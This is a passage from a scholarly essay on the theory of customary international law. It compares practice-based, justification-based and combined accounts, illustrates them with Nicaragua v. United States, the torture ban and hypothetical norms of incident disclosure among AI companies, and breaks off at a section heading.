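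According to Tasioulas, strong support from states and a strong moral case can together establish a custom with little practice behind it, or even with considerable practice against it. The reverse hardly ever happens, because *opinio juris* is always necessary, although a judge may sometimes have to infer it from practice.

Postema reports the position more starkly. In his summary, the ethical justification of the rule is central, and "state practice is not even necessary". He quotes a 2007 definition that requires the creation of the rule to be ethically justified. In 2015, however, Tasioulas used nearly the same words to describe what states must *think*. This later version would allow a bad rule to become custom, though a judge would want much better evidence, whereas the starker reading would rule it out however many governments approved.

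Lepard requires less than Tasioulas does. In his view, a custom forms once most states believe it is desirable to have an authoritative rule on the matter, either now or soon. Practice, treaties, official statements, national laws and court decisions are all evidence of that belief. The belief need not be a moral one. A landlocked state might want a rule that gives it a share of seabed revenue simply because it would profit. Tasioulas would not count that preference as *opinio juris* unless the state also judged the rule to be morally justified.

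Lepard's condition concerns what states believe, although lawyers often group him with Tasioulas. A historian with no moral opinions could refute a claimed custom by finding records in which most governments privately called the rule undesirable. On Tasioulas's account, the same records would count against the custom, but so would an argument that the rule is unjust, even if every government sincerely supported it. Lepard comes somewhat closer to this position by asking judges to assess states' beliefs in light of fundamental ethical principles. But states themselves have endorsed these principles, so the inquiry still starts from what states accept. In this respect his account is closer to Hart's than to the strict view that a rule must actually be justified.

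Lepard writes that before 1945, custom apparently allowed a state to treat its own citizens more or less as it liked. His theory can accept that this rule was once law, provided that governments wanted it to be. But someone who thinks a rule must actually be justified has to say that it was never law, however confidently the lawyers of the time relied on it.

The third version comes from John Finnis, a legal philosopher who revived the natural law tradition of Thomas Aquinas. Searl's *A Normative Theory of International Law Based on New Natural Law Theory* applies Finnis's ideas about authority and the common good to relations between states. On this approach, a custom has authority because it serves the common good of those who live under it. For example, two ships meeting head-on should each turn to starboard because crews need a shared rule and this is the one they have. Nobody has to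 show that starboard is morally better than port. The requirement for justification is easier to meet where people mainly need to coordinate than where a practice serves some of them at the expense of the rest. A norm of disclosing only harmless incidents would probably fail, even if every company sincerely approved of it, because it suits the companies and leaves the people their systems harm uninformed.

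### Custom that starts from declarations

If acceptance or merit can make up for limited practice, lawyers can reverse the traditional order of inquiry. To identify "modern" custom, they start from declarations and shared principles, then check them against conduct. Anthea Roberts has proposed a way to reconcile this approach with the traditional one.

One attraction of this view is that it allows rules to form quickly. A practice may take decades to settle, and Lepard notes that some problems need a rule sooner. One of his examples is the prospect of nuclear weapons in space, for which lawyers wanted a rule before there was any practice to observe. Since 1945, governments have also been able to state their views together in the United Nations General Assembly. Bin Cheng, a scholar of space law, concluded that *opinio juris* could develop among its members in a very short time and produce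 a new customary rule.

Modern custom also makes it easier to reform bad rules peacefully. If only practice can change a custom, the first states to try something better are breaking the law, and the rule changes only if enough of them keep breaking it. Tasioulas thinks this undermines the authority of custom, and he would let a large shift in states' moral views change the rule instead. The drawback is that states have less warning of what the law requires, because a shift in moral views is easier to overlook than a long-standing practice.

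### Nicaragua v. United States

The leading example of the modern approach is a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States in the 1980s. Nicaragua complained that the Americans had mined its waters, attacked its ports and oil installations, and armed the contras, rebels trying to overthrow its government. The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force between states, but the United States had excluded disputes under such treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges therefore had to decide whether custom contained a similar prohibition.

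The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 judgment that the two governments' agreement on the rule was not enough, because practice had to confirm it. The court then found most of its evidence of *opinio juris* in texts, mainly a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states. The judges held that governments which consented to the declaration had accepted its rules in their own right, beyond repeating their treaty promises. They also cited a 1928 inter-American resolution against aggression and the 1975 Helsinki accords.

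Practice was harder to deal with because states had often used force and interfered in one another's affairs. The Court answered in paragraph 186 of the judgment that a custom doesn't need perfect compliance. It is enough that states generally act consistently with the rule and that departures have generally been "treated as breaches of that rule", not as signs of a new one. A state that claims an exception for its conduct confirms the rule, as the International Law Commission later agreed. The Court added that this holds whether or not the exception really covers the conduct.

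By that reasoning, the United States helped to confirm the rule it was accused of breaking, because it pleaded that it was defending El Salvador against an armed attack. The judges rejected the plea. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of such an attack, or ask for help, until August 1984, about three years after the American operations began. The United States also had not reported any act of self-defence to the Security Council, as the Charter requires. The Court found that the mining, the attacks, and the arming and training of the contras all broke the customary rule against force. It found that supplying money alone was unlawful intervention but not a use of force.

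Anthony D'Amato complained that the Court had worked backwards, starting with an abstract rule, then finding acceptance of it in resolutions, and turning to practice only at the end. Theodor Meron, another international lawyer, called the Court's insistence on practice "more in the nature of a verbal protestation than a serious inquiry". *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas 1996) defends the judgment but concedes much of this criticism. Tasioulas observes that, on intervention, the judges asked only whether practice had created a new right to help rebels, and never whether it showed that the prohibition itself did not exist.

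Tasioulas builds his defence on a proposal by the American lawyer Frederic Kirgis that practice and *opinio juris* can substitute for each other along a sliding scale, and more readily when the conduct is destabilising or morally repugnant. He grounds that scale in Dworkin, the critic of Hart's theory, who thought a judge should choose the interpretation that fits the legal record well enough and also shows it in its best light. A ban on force serves peaceful coexistence, one of the basic purposes of international law, so Tasioulas accepts a poor fit with practice. He would require much more practice before accepting a rule about, say, the law of the sea.

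This is a reconstruction, however, because the judges did not say that the moral importance of the rule excused the weakness of the practice. The case shows only that their method is compatible with the justification-based account. Paragraph 186 fits equally well with the view of Hart's followers, who count criticism of lapses, and the excuses offenders offer, among the signs of a rule. The Court's use of resolutions is a bigger problem for practice-based theorists. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for a declaration, and by the International Law Commission's reasoning such a vote is weaker evidence than conduct that goes against the government's interests.

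### The ban on torture

Torture is a harder case for a theorist who relies on practice, because officials in many countries torture prisoners, yet lawyers widely accept the ban as customary law. Governments almost never claim a right to torture. Many lawyers also call the ban a peremptory norm, one that no treaty can override. Føllesdal lists it among the customary norms that states must obey without having explicitly consented to them. Lepard compares the ban with the rule against murder and argues that recent "enhanced interrogation" by Western and other powers should not be able to weaken it.

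Counting acts gives a confusing picture. Most police interviews involve no torture, but under the *Lotus* reasoning we cannot infer a sense of duty merely from the fact that officials refrain. Reactions are more informative, because torturers usually work in secret and their governments deny what happened or call it something else. Hart's followers can therefore say that a norm exists and that many people break it, though secrecy may also show only that a government fears embarrassment.

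Lepard can use the same evidence to show that states want an authoritative ban. Tasioulas has to use it differently, because he counts only actual conformity as practice and treats votes and statements as *opinio juris*. On his account, the practice may well be poor, but states' stated views and the overwhelming moral case make up for it.

Even justification-based theories seem to make the ban on torture depend on what governments think of it. Suppose that governments stopped hiding and condemning torture, and sincerely defended it as ordinary policing. Hart's signs of a rule would disappear, and so would the belief that Lepard requires. Tasioulas always requires *opinio juris*, so the ban would apparently lapse as custom on his account too, even though torture would be as wrong as before. To keep the legal rule, one would have to go as far as Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer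 whose proposal Tasioulas discusses. Tomuschat would deduce a few core rules, including those against torture and slavery, directly from basic values of humanity, without needing practice or *opinio juris*. Tasioulas objects that this could cut the law off from political reality, and he doubts that the result should be called custom.

Expectations don't explain the ban on torture well either. A prisoner has a claim not to be tortured even if the government never encouraged her to expect decent treatment, and a government that announced its cruelty in advance would wrong her just as much. Føllesdal does not claim that non-manipulation explains why some norms are peremptory, and the principle seems better suited to trade usages and boundary practices, where one party has arranged its affairs around another's conduct.

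### Wishes, judges and disagreement

Critics accuse these theorists of presenting their wishes as law. In *On Interpretivism and International Law*, Çali (2009) answers the charge that an account that uses moral judgment to identify law confuses what the law is with what it ought to be. Bruno Simma and Philip Alston made a similar objection to Kirgis, doubting that lawyers should reshape the whole concept of custom to reach a result on human rights, however admirable.

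Tasioulas has a partial answer. On his account, no custom requires rich states to share their medical patents with poor ones while governments decline to endorse it, however good the case for sharing. But he also requires less fit with the evidence when the values involved are more important. The evidence therefore constrains a judge least where the moral case seems strongest, which is also where she will be most tempted to ignore it. Tasioulas replies, following Dworkin, that a judge who always adjusts her standard of fit to suit her sense of justice isn't interpreting the law in good faith. That is sensible advice to a judge, but it gives the losing party little way to check whether she has followed it.

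A separate worry, which Lepard reports, is that judges will enforce their own "whims and wishes" and call them custom. Tasioulas is more open to this objection because he allows the views of campaigning organisations and academic experts to count towards *opinio juris* where appropriate. Lepard can answer it more easily because he ties custom to the beliefs of states. He adds that the traditional method was hardly democratic, since lawyers mostly studied the conduct of powerful states and ignored the rest. In the General Assembly, by contrast, every member has one vote.

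Insisting on practice may not restrain judges much. Padmanabhan, in *Separation anxiety*, observes that the International Court of Justice regularly declares norms customary without documenting either broad practice or a belief in legal duty. If so, judges already exercise a good deal of choice, and Tasioulas has a point that their decisions become more predictable once they state the values behind them. His point also counts against the *Nicaragua* judges, who left their values largely unstated. Tasioulas's critics have a much better case when an individual faces prison. Nobody should go to jail for an act that was not a crime at the time, and Meron defends the practice requirement in criminal cases for that reason.

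The most serious difficulty is that people disagree about what is justified. Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, warned in 1983 that judges who appealed to shared values would end up imposing the values of the most powerful or most numerous states on everyone else. He thought states with different religions and ideologies could live under the same law only if they could identify it without arguing about values. Tasioulas notes in *Prosper Weil and the Mask of Classicism* that the doctrines Weil attacked have since become more entrenched, but their acceptance by lawyers doesn't show that Weil was wrong about the danger.

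Tasioulas's better reply is that Weil himself relied on values. Weil defended his neutral method by arguing that it helps states coexist and cooperate, and few governments reject those aims. A judge who relies on them to prohibit aggression is hardly imposing an alien ideology. Tasioulas admits that such reasoning does not always produce a single right answer, but he denies that it permits just any answer.

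This works for aggression, and probably for torture. It works less well for questions such as how to divide a seabed, or whether a near miss is an incident that a company must disclose, because people who want to coexist can still disagree about what is fair. They often want a rule so that they can stop arguing. Tasioulas's *Custom, Jus Cogens, and Human Rights* (2015) links his account to the service conception of legitimacy, which holds that law has authority over people if they do better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. Raz, who developed that conception, concluded that law can't provide this service unless people can find out what it requires without reopening the questions it was supposed to settle, which is awkward for Tasioulas.

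## Views that combine practice and justification

Several writers try to avoid the difficulties of both views by combining practice and justification, though they disagree about how. Frederic Kirgis allows more of either practice or acceptance to make up for less of the other. Anthea Roberts uses principle to choose between rules that fit the practice, while Gerald Postema argues that practice and justification cannot be separated. Cristina Bicchieri looks for both in the expectations of the people who follow a norm.

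### Kirgis's sliding scale

Kirgis (1987) began *Custom on a Sliding Scale* with a test that law students traditionally learned from the American judge Manley Hudson. Several states had to act alike for a considerable time and regard the practice as required by international law or consistent with it, and other states had to acquiesce. Kirgis was commenting on the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the judges upheld a ban on force. That ban would have been hard to establish under Hudson's test because states had so often used force.

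Kirgis argued that when a practice is very frequent and consistent, a judge needs little or no separate proof of *opinio juris* (states' acceptance of the rule as law), unless the evidence shows that states acted for some non-legal reason. The less frequent and consistent the practice, the clearer this proof should be. In his view, clear acceptance can establish a rule even with little or no evidence that states follow it.

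In theory, then, strong acceptance of a rule can replace practice. Suppose a judge scores practice and acceptance from 0 to 10 each. If she adds the scores and requires a total of 10, a rule with full acceptance passes even if nobody follows it. If she multiplies them and requires 25, a rule can pass with scores of 5 and 5, or 10 and 2.5, but a rule that nobody follows fails however strongly it is accepted. Kirgis offered no formula, but his scale works like the sum.

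He did limit the exchange by requiring clearly demonstrated acceptance by governments, so the feelings of campaigners would not be enough. How readily a judge should let one element stand in for the other also depends on the conduct and on whether the proposed rule is reasonable. The test of reasonableness brings in justification, and with it the difficulty in Tasioulas's version of the scale, that a judge may ask for the least evidence when she feels most strongly.

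The scale also fails to distinguish a lack of practice from practice that contradicts the norm. When lawyers first wanted a rule against putting nuclear weapons into space, nobody had done so, and no government's conduct contradicted what it said. Many governments, by contrast, condemn torture but practise it, which is a reason to doubt that they mean it. A judge would do better to ask first whether contrary conduct weakens the evidence that states accept the norm, and then whether the remaining evidence of acceptance can make up for the missing practice.

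*Distinguishing the Legal Bindingness and Normative Content of Customary International Law*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, argues that *opinio juris* makes a custom legally binding while practice supplies its content. If so, neither can replace the other. Governments might all believe that some binding rule covers a subject, but without practice nobody would know what it required. This seems right for a rule that grew out of conduct, such as a coastal state's right to its continental shelf. It is less convincing where governments have set out the rule in a declaration, because the text gives the rule content before anyone acts on it.

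### Roberts and the best interpretation

Roberts (2001), in *Traditional and Modern Approaches to Customary International Law*, thought that traditional custom, drawn from what states do, has descriptive accuracy but may become an apology for whatever the powerful are doing, while modern custom, drawn from what states declare, has normative appeal but may be utopian. The contrast between apology and utopia comes from the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, who thought that international lawyers were always moving between the two.

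Roberts rejected the sliding scale in favour of her "reflective interpretive approach". Like Tasioulas, she took the idea of interpretation from Dworkin, but she used it to replace the scale instead of defending it. An interpreter first gathers what states have done and said, and discards any proposed rule that fits too little of it. The interpreter then chooses the remaining rule that principle best supports. Roberts also drew on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they agree.

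Kirgis asks whether the evidence for one proposed rule is strong enough, whereas Roberts compares rules. The difference matters in the North Sea case. Countries that face each other across water often find a median line fair, so the fifteen boundaries fit both compulsory equidistance and a duty to reach an equitable agreement. Roberts can then choose between the two rules on principle, which favours the second because it is fairer to West Germany. The Court's decision makes good sense on this approach, although the judges did not describe their reasoning that way.

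Whether Roberts offers a usable method or only a name for one depends on how closely she requires a rule to fit past practice. Suppose an industry has had forty incidents. The companies disclosed all thirty that harmed nobody and concealed eight of the ten that did harm. The rule "disclose every incident" fits 32 of the 40 cases, or 80 per cent. The rule "disclose harmless incidents and conceal the rest" fits 38, or 95 per cent. If a rule must fit at least three-quarters of the cases, both rules qualify, and full disclosure is preferred on principle. If it must fit nine-tenths, full disclosure is ruled out before anyone considers whether it is fair.

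Roberts sets no such figure, and a percentage would be too crude anyway. The interpreter must also consider what the companies said about the eight incidents they concealed. If they denied the incidents when challenged, the concealment looks like a breach of a duty to disclose. If they openly defended the concealment, it looks like part of a narrower rule. Two careful interpreters could still disagree about whether full disclosure fits well enough. The approach does constrain interpreters, because they must reject attractive rules that fit hardly any of the record and name the alternatives, but it gives little help when the result depends on the choice of threshold.

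Roberts has a better answer than Tasioulas to the worry that judges will impose their own morality. She used "moral principles" to mean shared values that a representative majority of states have recognised in treaties and declarations, so an interpreter can check a principle against those documents. But the principle then rests on acceptance, and a critic who thinks the shared values are unjust can't use them to show it. In this respect Roberts is closer to Lepard, who also starts from what states endorse, than to anyone who requires that a rule actually be justified.

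### Postema on reasons and accountability

Kirgis and Roberts both begin with evidence of conduct and evidence of acceptance. Postema objects to this starting point, which he calls the additive conception of custom. On this conception, a judge finds a regularity and then looks for a belief to add to it. He thinks his objection also applies to Tasioulas and Lepard, because they accept the division between outward behaviour and inward attitude and then give behaviour a minor role.

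Postema's argument begins with the problem that an observer can find indefinitely many patterns in the same acts. A defender of the additive conception can reply that the participants' beliefs determine which pattern is the right one. On this view, if every company says it follows the rule "disclose incidents", that is the rule. Postema answers that the words alone don't determine what the rule covers. Suppose one company thinks a near miss is an incident and another does not. Both say the same words and, until one of them has a near miss, behave the same way, so they may be following different rules without knowing it.

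On his account, how the companies use the rule with one another would settle the matter. They cite it as a reason for what they do, and others judge whether their conduct complies with it. Without this accountability, a company that kept quiet about a near miss could always say it had followed its own version of the rule, and nobody could tell whether it had broken one rule or followed another.

People who take part in a customary practice therefore commit themselves to four things, according to Postema:

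- They judge some conduct correct and other conduct mistaken.
- They act on these judgments when the occasion arises.
- They challenge conduct that falls short.
- They accept an appeal to the same judgments as a defence of what someone did or as a valid criticism of it.

The list resembles Hart's signs of a rule, but Postema treats making a commitment as giving other people the standing to hold one to it, rather than as a state of mind that an observer could record. A player who joins a game, for example, can no longer complain when the others enforce its rules. The lawyer Lon Fuller had a similar contrast in mind when he said that customs are not like a path that hikers follow because someone blazed it. The hikers copy the pathfinder but owe one another nothing for doing so.

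The account accommodates disagreement well. Postema expects disputes over near misses, especially when the stakes are high, and thinks they can be a normal part of a healthy custom. If a rule existed only where everyone had the same one in mind, such a dispute would show that there was no rule about near misses. Postema also sees nothing absurd in a custom that forms very quickly. He suggests that lawyers usually ask for a long history because it helps them tell a real custom from a passing fashion or wishful thinking.

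It is less clear how he could show that a custom is absent. In easy cases, he can look at how people describe and defend their conduct. For example, states that roll out a red carpet describe it only as a courtesy. If companies drop a test and neither they nor anyone else thinks this needs explaining, there is probably no norm that requires testing.

But Postema holds that substantive argument, not this evidence, ultimately decides whether a norm belongs to the practice. Even the whole community lacks final authority on the question, and no one can dismiss a proposed reading merely because it is new or unpopular. Suppose a single researcher argues that the industry's disclosure norm already covers near misses, although every company denies it. She might be right if her reading makes better sense of what the companies do and the reasons they give. An observer would have to refute her argument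 before reporting that no such norm exists.

This is a problem for a historian or a regulator who wants to compare industries without taking sides. It is less of a problem for a judge, who has to take part in the argument anyway. Postema reduces the problem by insisting that arguments about a practice be tested against what people actually do, and by allowing a legal system to require proof of both practice and *opinio juris* as a rule of evidence. A lawyer could therefore accept his whole theory and still use the International Law Commission's test in court. Postema also separates how a practice guides people from why they should obey it. Explaining why they should obey requires a further argument about the aims of the practice and the values at stake, which his account leaves room for but does not supply.

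### Bicchieri's two expectations

Bicchieri wants to explain what people do, and she defines norms in terms that a researcher could measure. Lawless sets out Bicchieri's theory in *Social Norms and Social Practices* before criticising it. The theory distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they believe most people in their reference network (the people who matter to them) follow it and most think one ought to. People comply when they hold both beliefs.

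An American driver's preference for keeping right depends only on an empirical expectation, that other drivers will keep right too. If she also waits at a red light when she could cross safely and nobody would catch her, she may be deferring to other drivers' belief that running the light is wrong. In one of Bicchieri's examples, a new mother in Sierra Leone may become convinced that colostrum, the first milk after birth, is good for her baby and still withhold it, because other mothers do and her mother-in-law expects it. Convincing her about nutrition changes her own opinion, but not her expectations about what other mothers do or what her mother-in-law wants.

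The example also shows that the theory requires little justification for a norm to exist. The practice harms babies, yet a norm supports it. Lawless points out that the norm could exist even if most people privately disapproved of it, as long as each thought the others approved. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors regard this as a defect in the theory, while Lawless considers it a strength. Bicchieri's account combines practice and justification only in a limited sense, because the justification that matters is the one people attribute to each other.

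In her earlier book, *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri also gave a utility function, a formula for how much a person values an outcome once the norm counts. In simplified form it is

*U* = π − *kL*

Here π is the person's ordinary payoff, and *L* is the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes to anyone but the person who broke it. The number *k*, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive the person is to the norm. Someone with a *k* of zero cares only about π.

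In the dilemma version of the disclosure game, a company that conceals alone raises its payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers its rival's by 3. With the norm in place, concealing alone yields 5 − 3*k*. The company keeps disclosing if 3 ≥ 5 − 3*k*, or *k* ≥ 2/3. When *k* is 1, concealing alone yields 2, the same as when staff and customers blamed the company.

Mutual concealment remains stable, however sensitive the companies are. Under the norm, each company should disclose if the other does, so neither breaks it when both conceal, and each earns 1. A company that disclosed alone would earn 0, minus 3*k* because it also minds its rival's breach. The norm therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination game, as blame does.

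How much confidence the companies need in each other depends on *k*. If a company thinks its rival will disclose with probability *p*, disclosing is worth 3*p* − 3*k*(1 − *p*) and concealing is worth *p*(5 − 3*k*) + (1 − *p*). When *k* is 1, disclosing is at least as good as concealing only if *p* is 0.8 or more. The threshold falls to about 0.64 when *k* is 2, but stays above one half however large *k* is. A conscientious company may still conceal if it expects its rival to, which is why Bicchieri needs the empirical expectation as well as the normative one.

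The formula leaves open why a company has a given sensitivity. Lawless complains that Bicchieri sometimes describes people as deferring to the judgment of others and sometimes as avoiding their anger. The difference is large for concealment. Suppose a company minds a breach only when others discover it, and they discover half of all concealed incidents. It expects to lose 1.5*k* rather than 3*k* by concealing, so its sensitivity must be at least 4/3. If others discover one incident in ten, it must be at least 6.7. A company that sincerely defers to the norm still needs a sensitivity of only 2/3, however likely discovery is.

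Lawless's main objection, which concerns the reference network, adapts Hart's argument against the idea that law consists of a sovereign's commands. Some rules must exist before a parliament can command anything, because they determine who belongs to it and how it makes decisions. Similarly, if mothers in a community generally defer to their mothers-in-law, a norm probably already gives mothers-in-law authority over childcare. Bicchieri can't explain that norm by pointing to the deference it produces.

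The objection is serious if Bicchieri's definition is meant to cover every norm, but it weakens her predictions much less. A researcher can ask companies which people's opinions matter to them, measure what the companies expect of those people, and see whether the companies' conduct changes when those expectations do, without knowing how those people came to matter. This method can't show whether the deference is deserved, a question on which Bicchieri's theory is as neutral as Hart's.

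### Several kinds of custom

These theorists may also be describing different things. Cohen (2024) argues in *Interpreting the Plural Sources of CIL* that lawyers use the word "custom" for at least three sources of law, each with its own claim to authority.

Cohen's Negotiated Law comes from continual claims, protests and compromises. States accept it because they can join the bargaining and because the surviving rules have proved workable. The spread of claims to the continental shelf after Truman's proclamation fits this pattern. Legislated Law begins when someone proposes a rule in a fixed form and states then accept or reject it, more or less as voters would. Cohen thinks the International Court of Justice treated the 1970 declaration on friendly relations this way in *Nicaragua*. Adjudicated Law comes from judges, and its authority rests on delegation, expertise and impartial reasoning.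 International criminal courts, for example, had to work out what state of mind each crime requires because there was no useful state practice to follow.

If Cohen is right, some long disputes are less about evidence than they appear to be. For example, states disagree about whether a state may use force against an armed group in another state's territory when that other state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. Supporters of the rule tend to cite what states attacked by such groups have done and how others have responded. Many opponents ask whether states ever agreed to the rule, given the text of the United Nations Charter, and more examples of practice will not persuade them. Other opponents rely on what the International Court of Justice has already said about self-defence.

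The proposal also limits Postema's theory, which Cohen treats as a description of Negotiated Law. Constant argument among participants may explain custom well among a few states that deal with one another all the time, but poorly among two hundred. The same distinction could apply to an industry. Rivals might develop a norm of testing through years of complaints and excuses, companies might adopt one together in a code, or a court might announce one when deciding what reasonable care requires.

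Cohen's account is weakest when a claimed rule succeeds under one description and fails under another. He says that an interpreter must identify the right source, but concedes that this is often difficult and that people slip from one kind of argument to another. In his view, Article 38 and the two-element test survive because they let states argue within a common framework without agreeing on why custom has authority. That explains how the International Law Commission could settle on a test without addressing the theory, but it gives a judge no way to decide which kind of authority should prevail.

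### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on whether a practice that companies began voluntarily is binding. In the table, a practice is binding if others treat a company that stops following it as having broken a rule rather than merely changed its policy. The strict justification-based view also requires that they be right to do so. Cohen has no row because, on his proposal, the answer depends on the kind of custom.

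| Account | When a voluntary practice starts to bind | What would show it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice-based (Hart) | Companies generally follow it and treat a lapse as a good reason for criticism | Others blame a company that stops, and it apologises, denies the lapse or offers an excuse | Companies stop and nobody objects |
| Justification-based (strict version) | There is good reason to hold companies to it, for instance because they encouraged others to rely on it | A sound argument from reliance, fairness or the common good | The reason disappears, even if companies carry on as before |
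| Combined: Kirgis | Practice and acceptance are strong enough together, and a judge asks for less where the conduct is worse | Long and uniform practice, or clear acceptance of a duty with less practice behind it | One element weakens and the other no longer makes up for it |
| Combined: Roberts | A rule fits enough of the record, and shared principles support it better than its rivals | A comparison of each possible rule with what companies have done and said | Contrary conduct leaves the rule with too little fit, or a rival rule gains better support |
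| Combined: Postema | Companies use the rule to justify and challenge conduct, and it has a place among their other norms | Companies explain departures in the rule's own terms, and others assess the explanations | Nobody gives or accepts the rule as a reason any more, even if the routine survives |
| Combined: Bicchieri | Enough companies prefer to comply because they expect others to comply and to think that they should | Compliance rises or falls when researchers or events change those expectations | Companies learn that others have stopped, or that few ever thought stopping was wrong |

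## How a custom can begin before anyone is bound by it

Every account in the table allows a voluntary practice to become binding. An old argument suggests that this can happen only by mistake. Suppose that an AI company publishes its safety test results with a new model, and no developer has done so before. It can't be obeying a custom, because there is none to obey. Yet a few years later ten companies publish, and people treat a developer that doesn't as having broken a rule. If *opinio juris* means believing that the rule already exists, the change is hard to explain:

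1. A custom comes into existence only if people follow a practice because they believe it already binds them.
2. Before the custom exists, the practice does not bind them, so their belief is false.
3. Every custom therefore begins in a mistake.

Levine (2005), in *The Chronological Paradox in Customary International Law*, argues that the puzzle does practical harm because some writers treat the incoherence as a licence to declare whatever rules they like, while others treat it as proof that customary law is an illusion.

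A court that applies the two-element test can reduce the problem by looking at the practice as it stands when the dispute arises. The first company then need not have felt any obligation, as long as the later ones do. But whoever first believes that custom requires publication is still wrong, because too few others agree at that time.

*Proving Customary Norms* (Mattei-Gentili, 2026) sets out three responses that the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio saw to the argument that custom rests on error. One can accept that it does. One can hold that the norm existed before the practice, so that *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally binding, was true all along. Or one can remove *opinio juris* from the definition of custom, as Bobbio preferred.

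The problem with saying that the norm came first is that practice then reveals the norm but does nothing to create it. A critic could have accused every developer of breaking the rule years before anyone published a result. Developers may have owed the public that information, but that duty would have been moral rather than customary. Most later writers instead reject the first premise and replace the belief with something else.

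### Mistakes and hopes

A custom can plausibly begin with a mistake. The second company may publish its results because its lawyers misread a regulation, and the third because it assumes the first two have a good reason to. By the time anyone checks, customers rely on the results and complain when a company doesn't publish them. Mattei-Gentili sees no problem with a norm that began this way, because its origin doesn't make it any less of a norm.

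But this fails as a general theory. In *Customary Law and Articulation Theories*, the economist Vincy Fon and the legal scholar Francesco Parisi object that it can't explain how customs arise among people who know exactly what the law is. The officials behind Truman's claim to the continental shelf can hardly have thought they were following an established custom.

Finnis described how a custom can begin without anyone mistakenly believing they are already bound. People can judge that a common rule on some matter would be good, and that a particular pattern of conduct would be suitable if others generally adopted it. Both judgments can be true before any rule exists. Once enough others have adopted the pattern or acquiesced in it, people can reasonably treat it as authoritative. Lepard's condition, a general belief that an authoritative rule is desirable now or soon, can also be met without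 that mistake. The first company to publish could correctly hold all these beliefs.

People who agree that they should have a rule may still not have one. Finnis says convergence makes the difference, but he leaves people to judge how much is enough. Lepard's theory has more trouble with a company that publishes its results and also lobbies for a statute to make everyone publish. The company clearly wants an authoritative rule, which on his theory is some evidence of a custom, but it may be lobbying because it thinks nothing yet obliges its rivals to publish.

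### Stating a rule before knowing one's role

D'Amato requires a public act, which he calls articulation, instead of a private belief. The first company publishes its results and announces that developers of powerful models should do the same. Other companies can accept this claim by publishing their own results or contest it by protesting, as governments did over Chile's and Peru's claims to the sea. Nobody has to believe that the rule already exists. An observer can also date and quote the claim, which is seldom possible with a belief.

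Fon and Parisi built a mathematical model to find out what difference stating a rule makes. In their example, one party is in danger and another decides how much effort *e* to put into a rescue. The rescuer loses *ae*² and the other party gains *be*, so their combined gain is largest when *e* = *b*/2*a*.

In the first version, a custom grows out of practice and the players know their roles. The first rescuer pays the cost today. In each later period he will need rescue with probability π and will have to rescue someone else with probability 1 − π. Fon and Parisi assume at first that everyone will match the effort he sets now. If he discounts the future at a rate *r*, his best choice is

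*e* = π*b* / [2*a*(*r* + 1 − π)]

In the second version, the players state a rule before anyone knows who will be in danger. Nobody pays anything today, and a player's preferred rule is

*e* = π*b* / [2*a*(1 − π)]

The discount rate has dropped out, because the costs and the benefits now both lie in the future and discounting shrinks them equally.

To illustrate the effect on welfare with invented numbers, let *a* be 1, *b* be 8 and *r* be 0.5. The best effort is then 4, at which the rescuer loses 16 and the rescued player gains 32, for a net gain of 16 per rescue. If each player is as likely to need rescue as to provide it, the first rescuer in the practice version makes an effort of only 2, because that leaves him 8 ahead over time, while an effort of 4 would only let him break even. The net gain per rescue falls to 12. Players who state the rule in advance choose an effort of 4 and get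 the full gain of 16.

The practice version does worse as the group grows or as the custom takes longer to form, because the first rescuer has less reason to expect a return. Neither change affects the effort players write into a rule stated in advance, though both make them less willing to propose one. Doubt about whether others will follow lowers effort in both versions. Fon and Parisi infer that courts should ask for fewer instances of a practice when occasions for it are rare, and should prefer standards the parties stated before their dispute over those they advocate afterwards.

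Fon and Parisi also conclude that articulation always improves the parties' incentives, but their formulas show only that it raises effort. A player who expects to need rescue three times in four would propose an effort of 12, which costs 144 and yields 96, a loss of 48 on every rescue. In the practice version he would choose exactly 4. A player who expects to need rescue one time in four would propose about 1.3, and the model does not determine whose proposal wins. Fon and Parisi acknowledge that the stated rule is optimal only when the two roles are equally likely.

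A developer that already has embarrassing test results is in the first rescuer's position, and will probably favour a weak rule on publication. It could have accepted a stricter rule a year earlier, when any company might have had the bad results. But a company that expects to read its rivals' results much more often than it publishes its own has reason to demand too strict a rule.

Nobody in Fon and Parisi's model is mistaken about the law. The first rescuer acts at a loss because he wants a rule that will protect him later. D'Amato required an act as well as words, but Fon and Parisi let statements alone create a custom. They assume that players will keep to the rule they have stated. However, a player who praised generous rescues would save money by breaking that rule when he becomes the rescuer, and the model includes no incentive for him to keep it.

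### Words that create obligations

To explain how the words themselves could matter, Levine draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people often use language to do things rather than describe them. Someone who says "I promise" makes a promise, and it would be odd to reply that the statement is false. Levine thinks that governments use the language of obligation in a similar way when a custom is forming. On his view, a company that says "developers owe the public their test results" is trying to get others to treat publication as owed, not misreporting an existing rule. There is no false belief, so the second premise of the puzzle fails along with the first.

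Such words work only in the right setting. A bet needs someone to take it, and a passer-by can't marry a couple by pronouncing them married. No company has the authority to make rules for its rivals, so Levine has to explain what else could make its words work. He points to an existing practice of giving and demanding reasons, in which participants disagree to some extent about which claims are proper. A speaker defends a new rule by appealing to older ones, and the others accept or reject the defence. The developer might argue, for example, that manufacturers already have to warn buyers of known defects.

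Levine tested the idea on the claim that states may use force to stop atrocities abroad, which NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo had made urgent. He concluded that such a norm was not yet established, but that customary law could accommodate it. The conclusion is plausible, though it shows how much his account leaves to argument. He explains well how a group that already has rules can acquire another, but less well how a group without any could acquire its first. This limit matters little for AI companies, which have plenty of older rules to appeal to. A greater difficulty, which he shares with Postema, is that an observer has to join the argument to decide which appeals deserve to succeed.

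### What a custom is and how a court proves it

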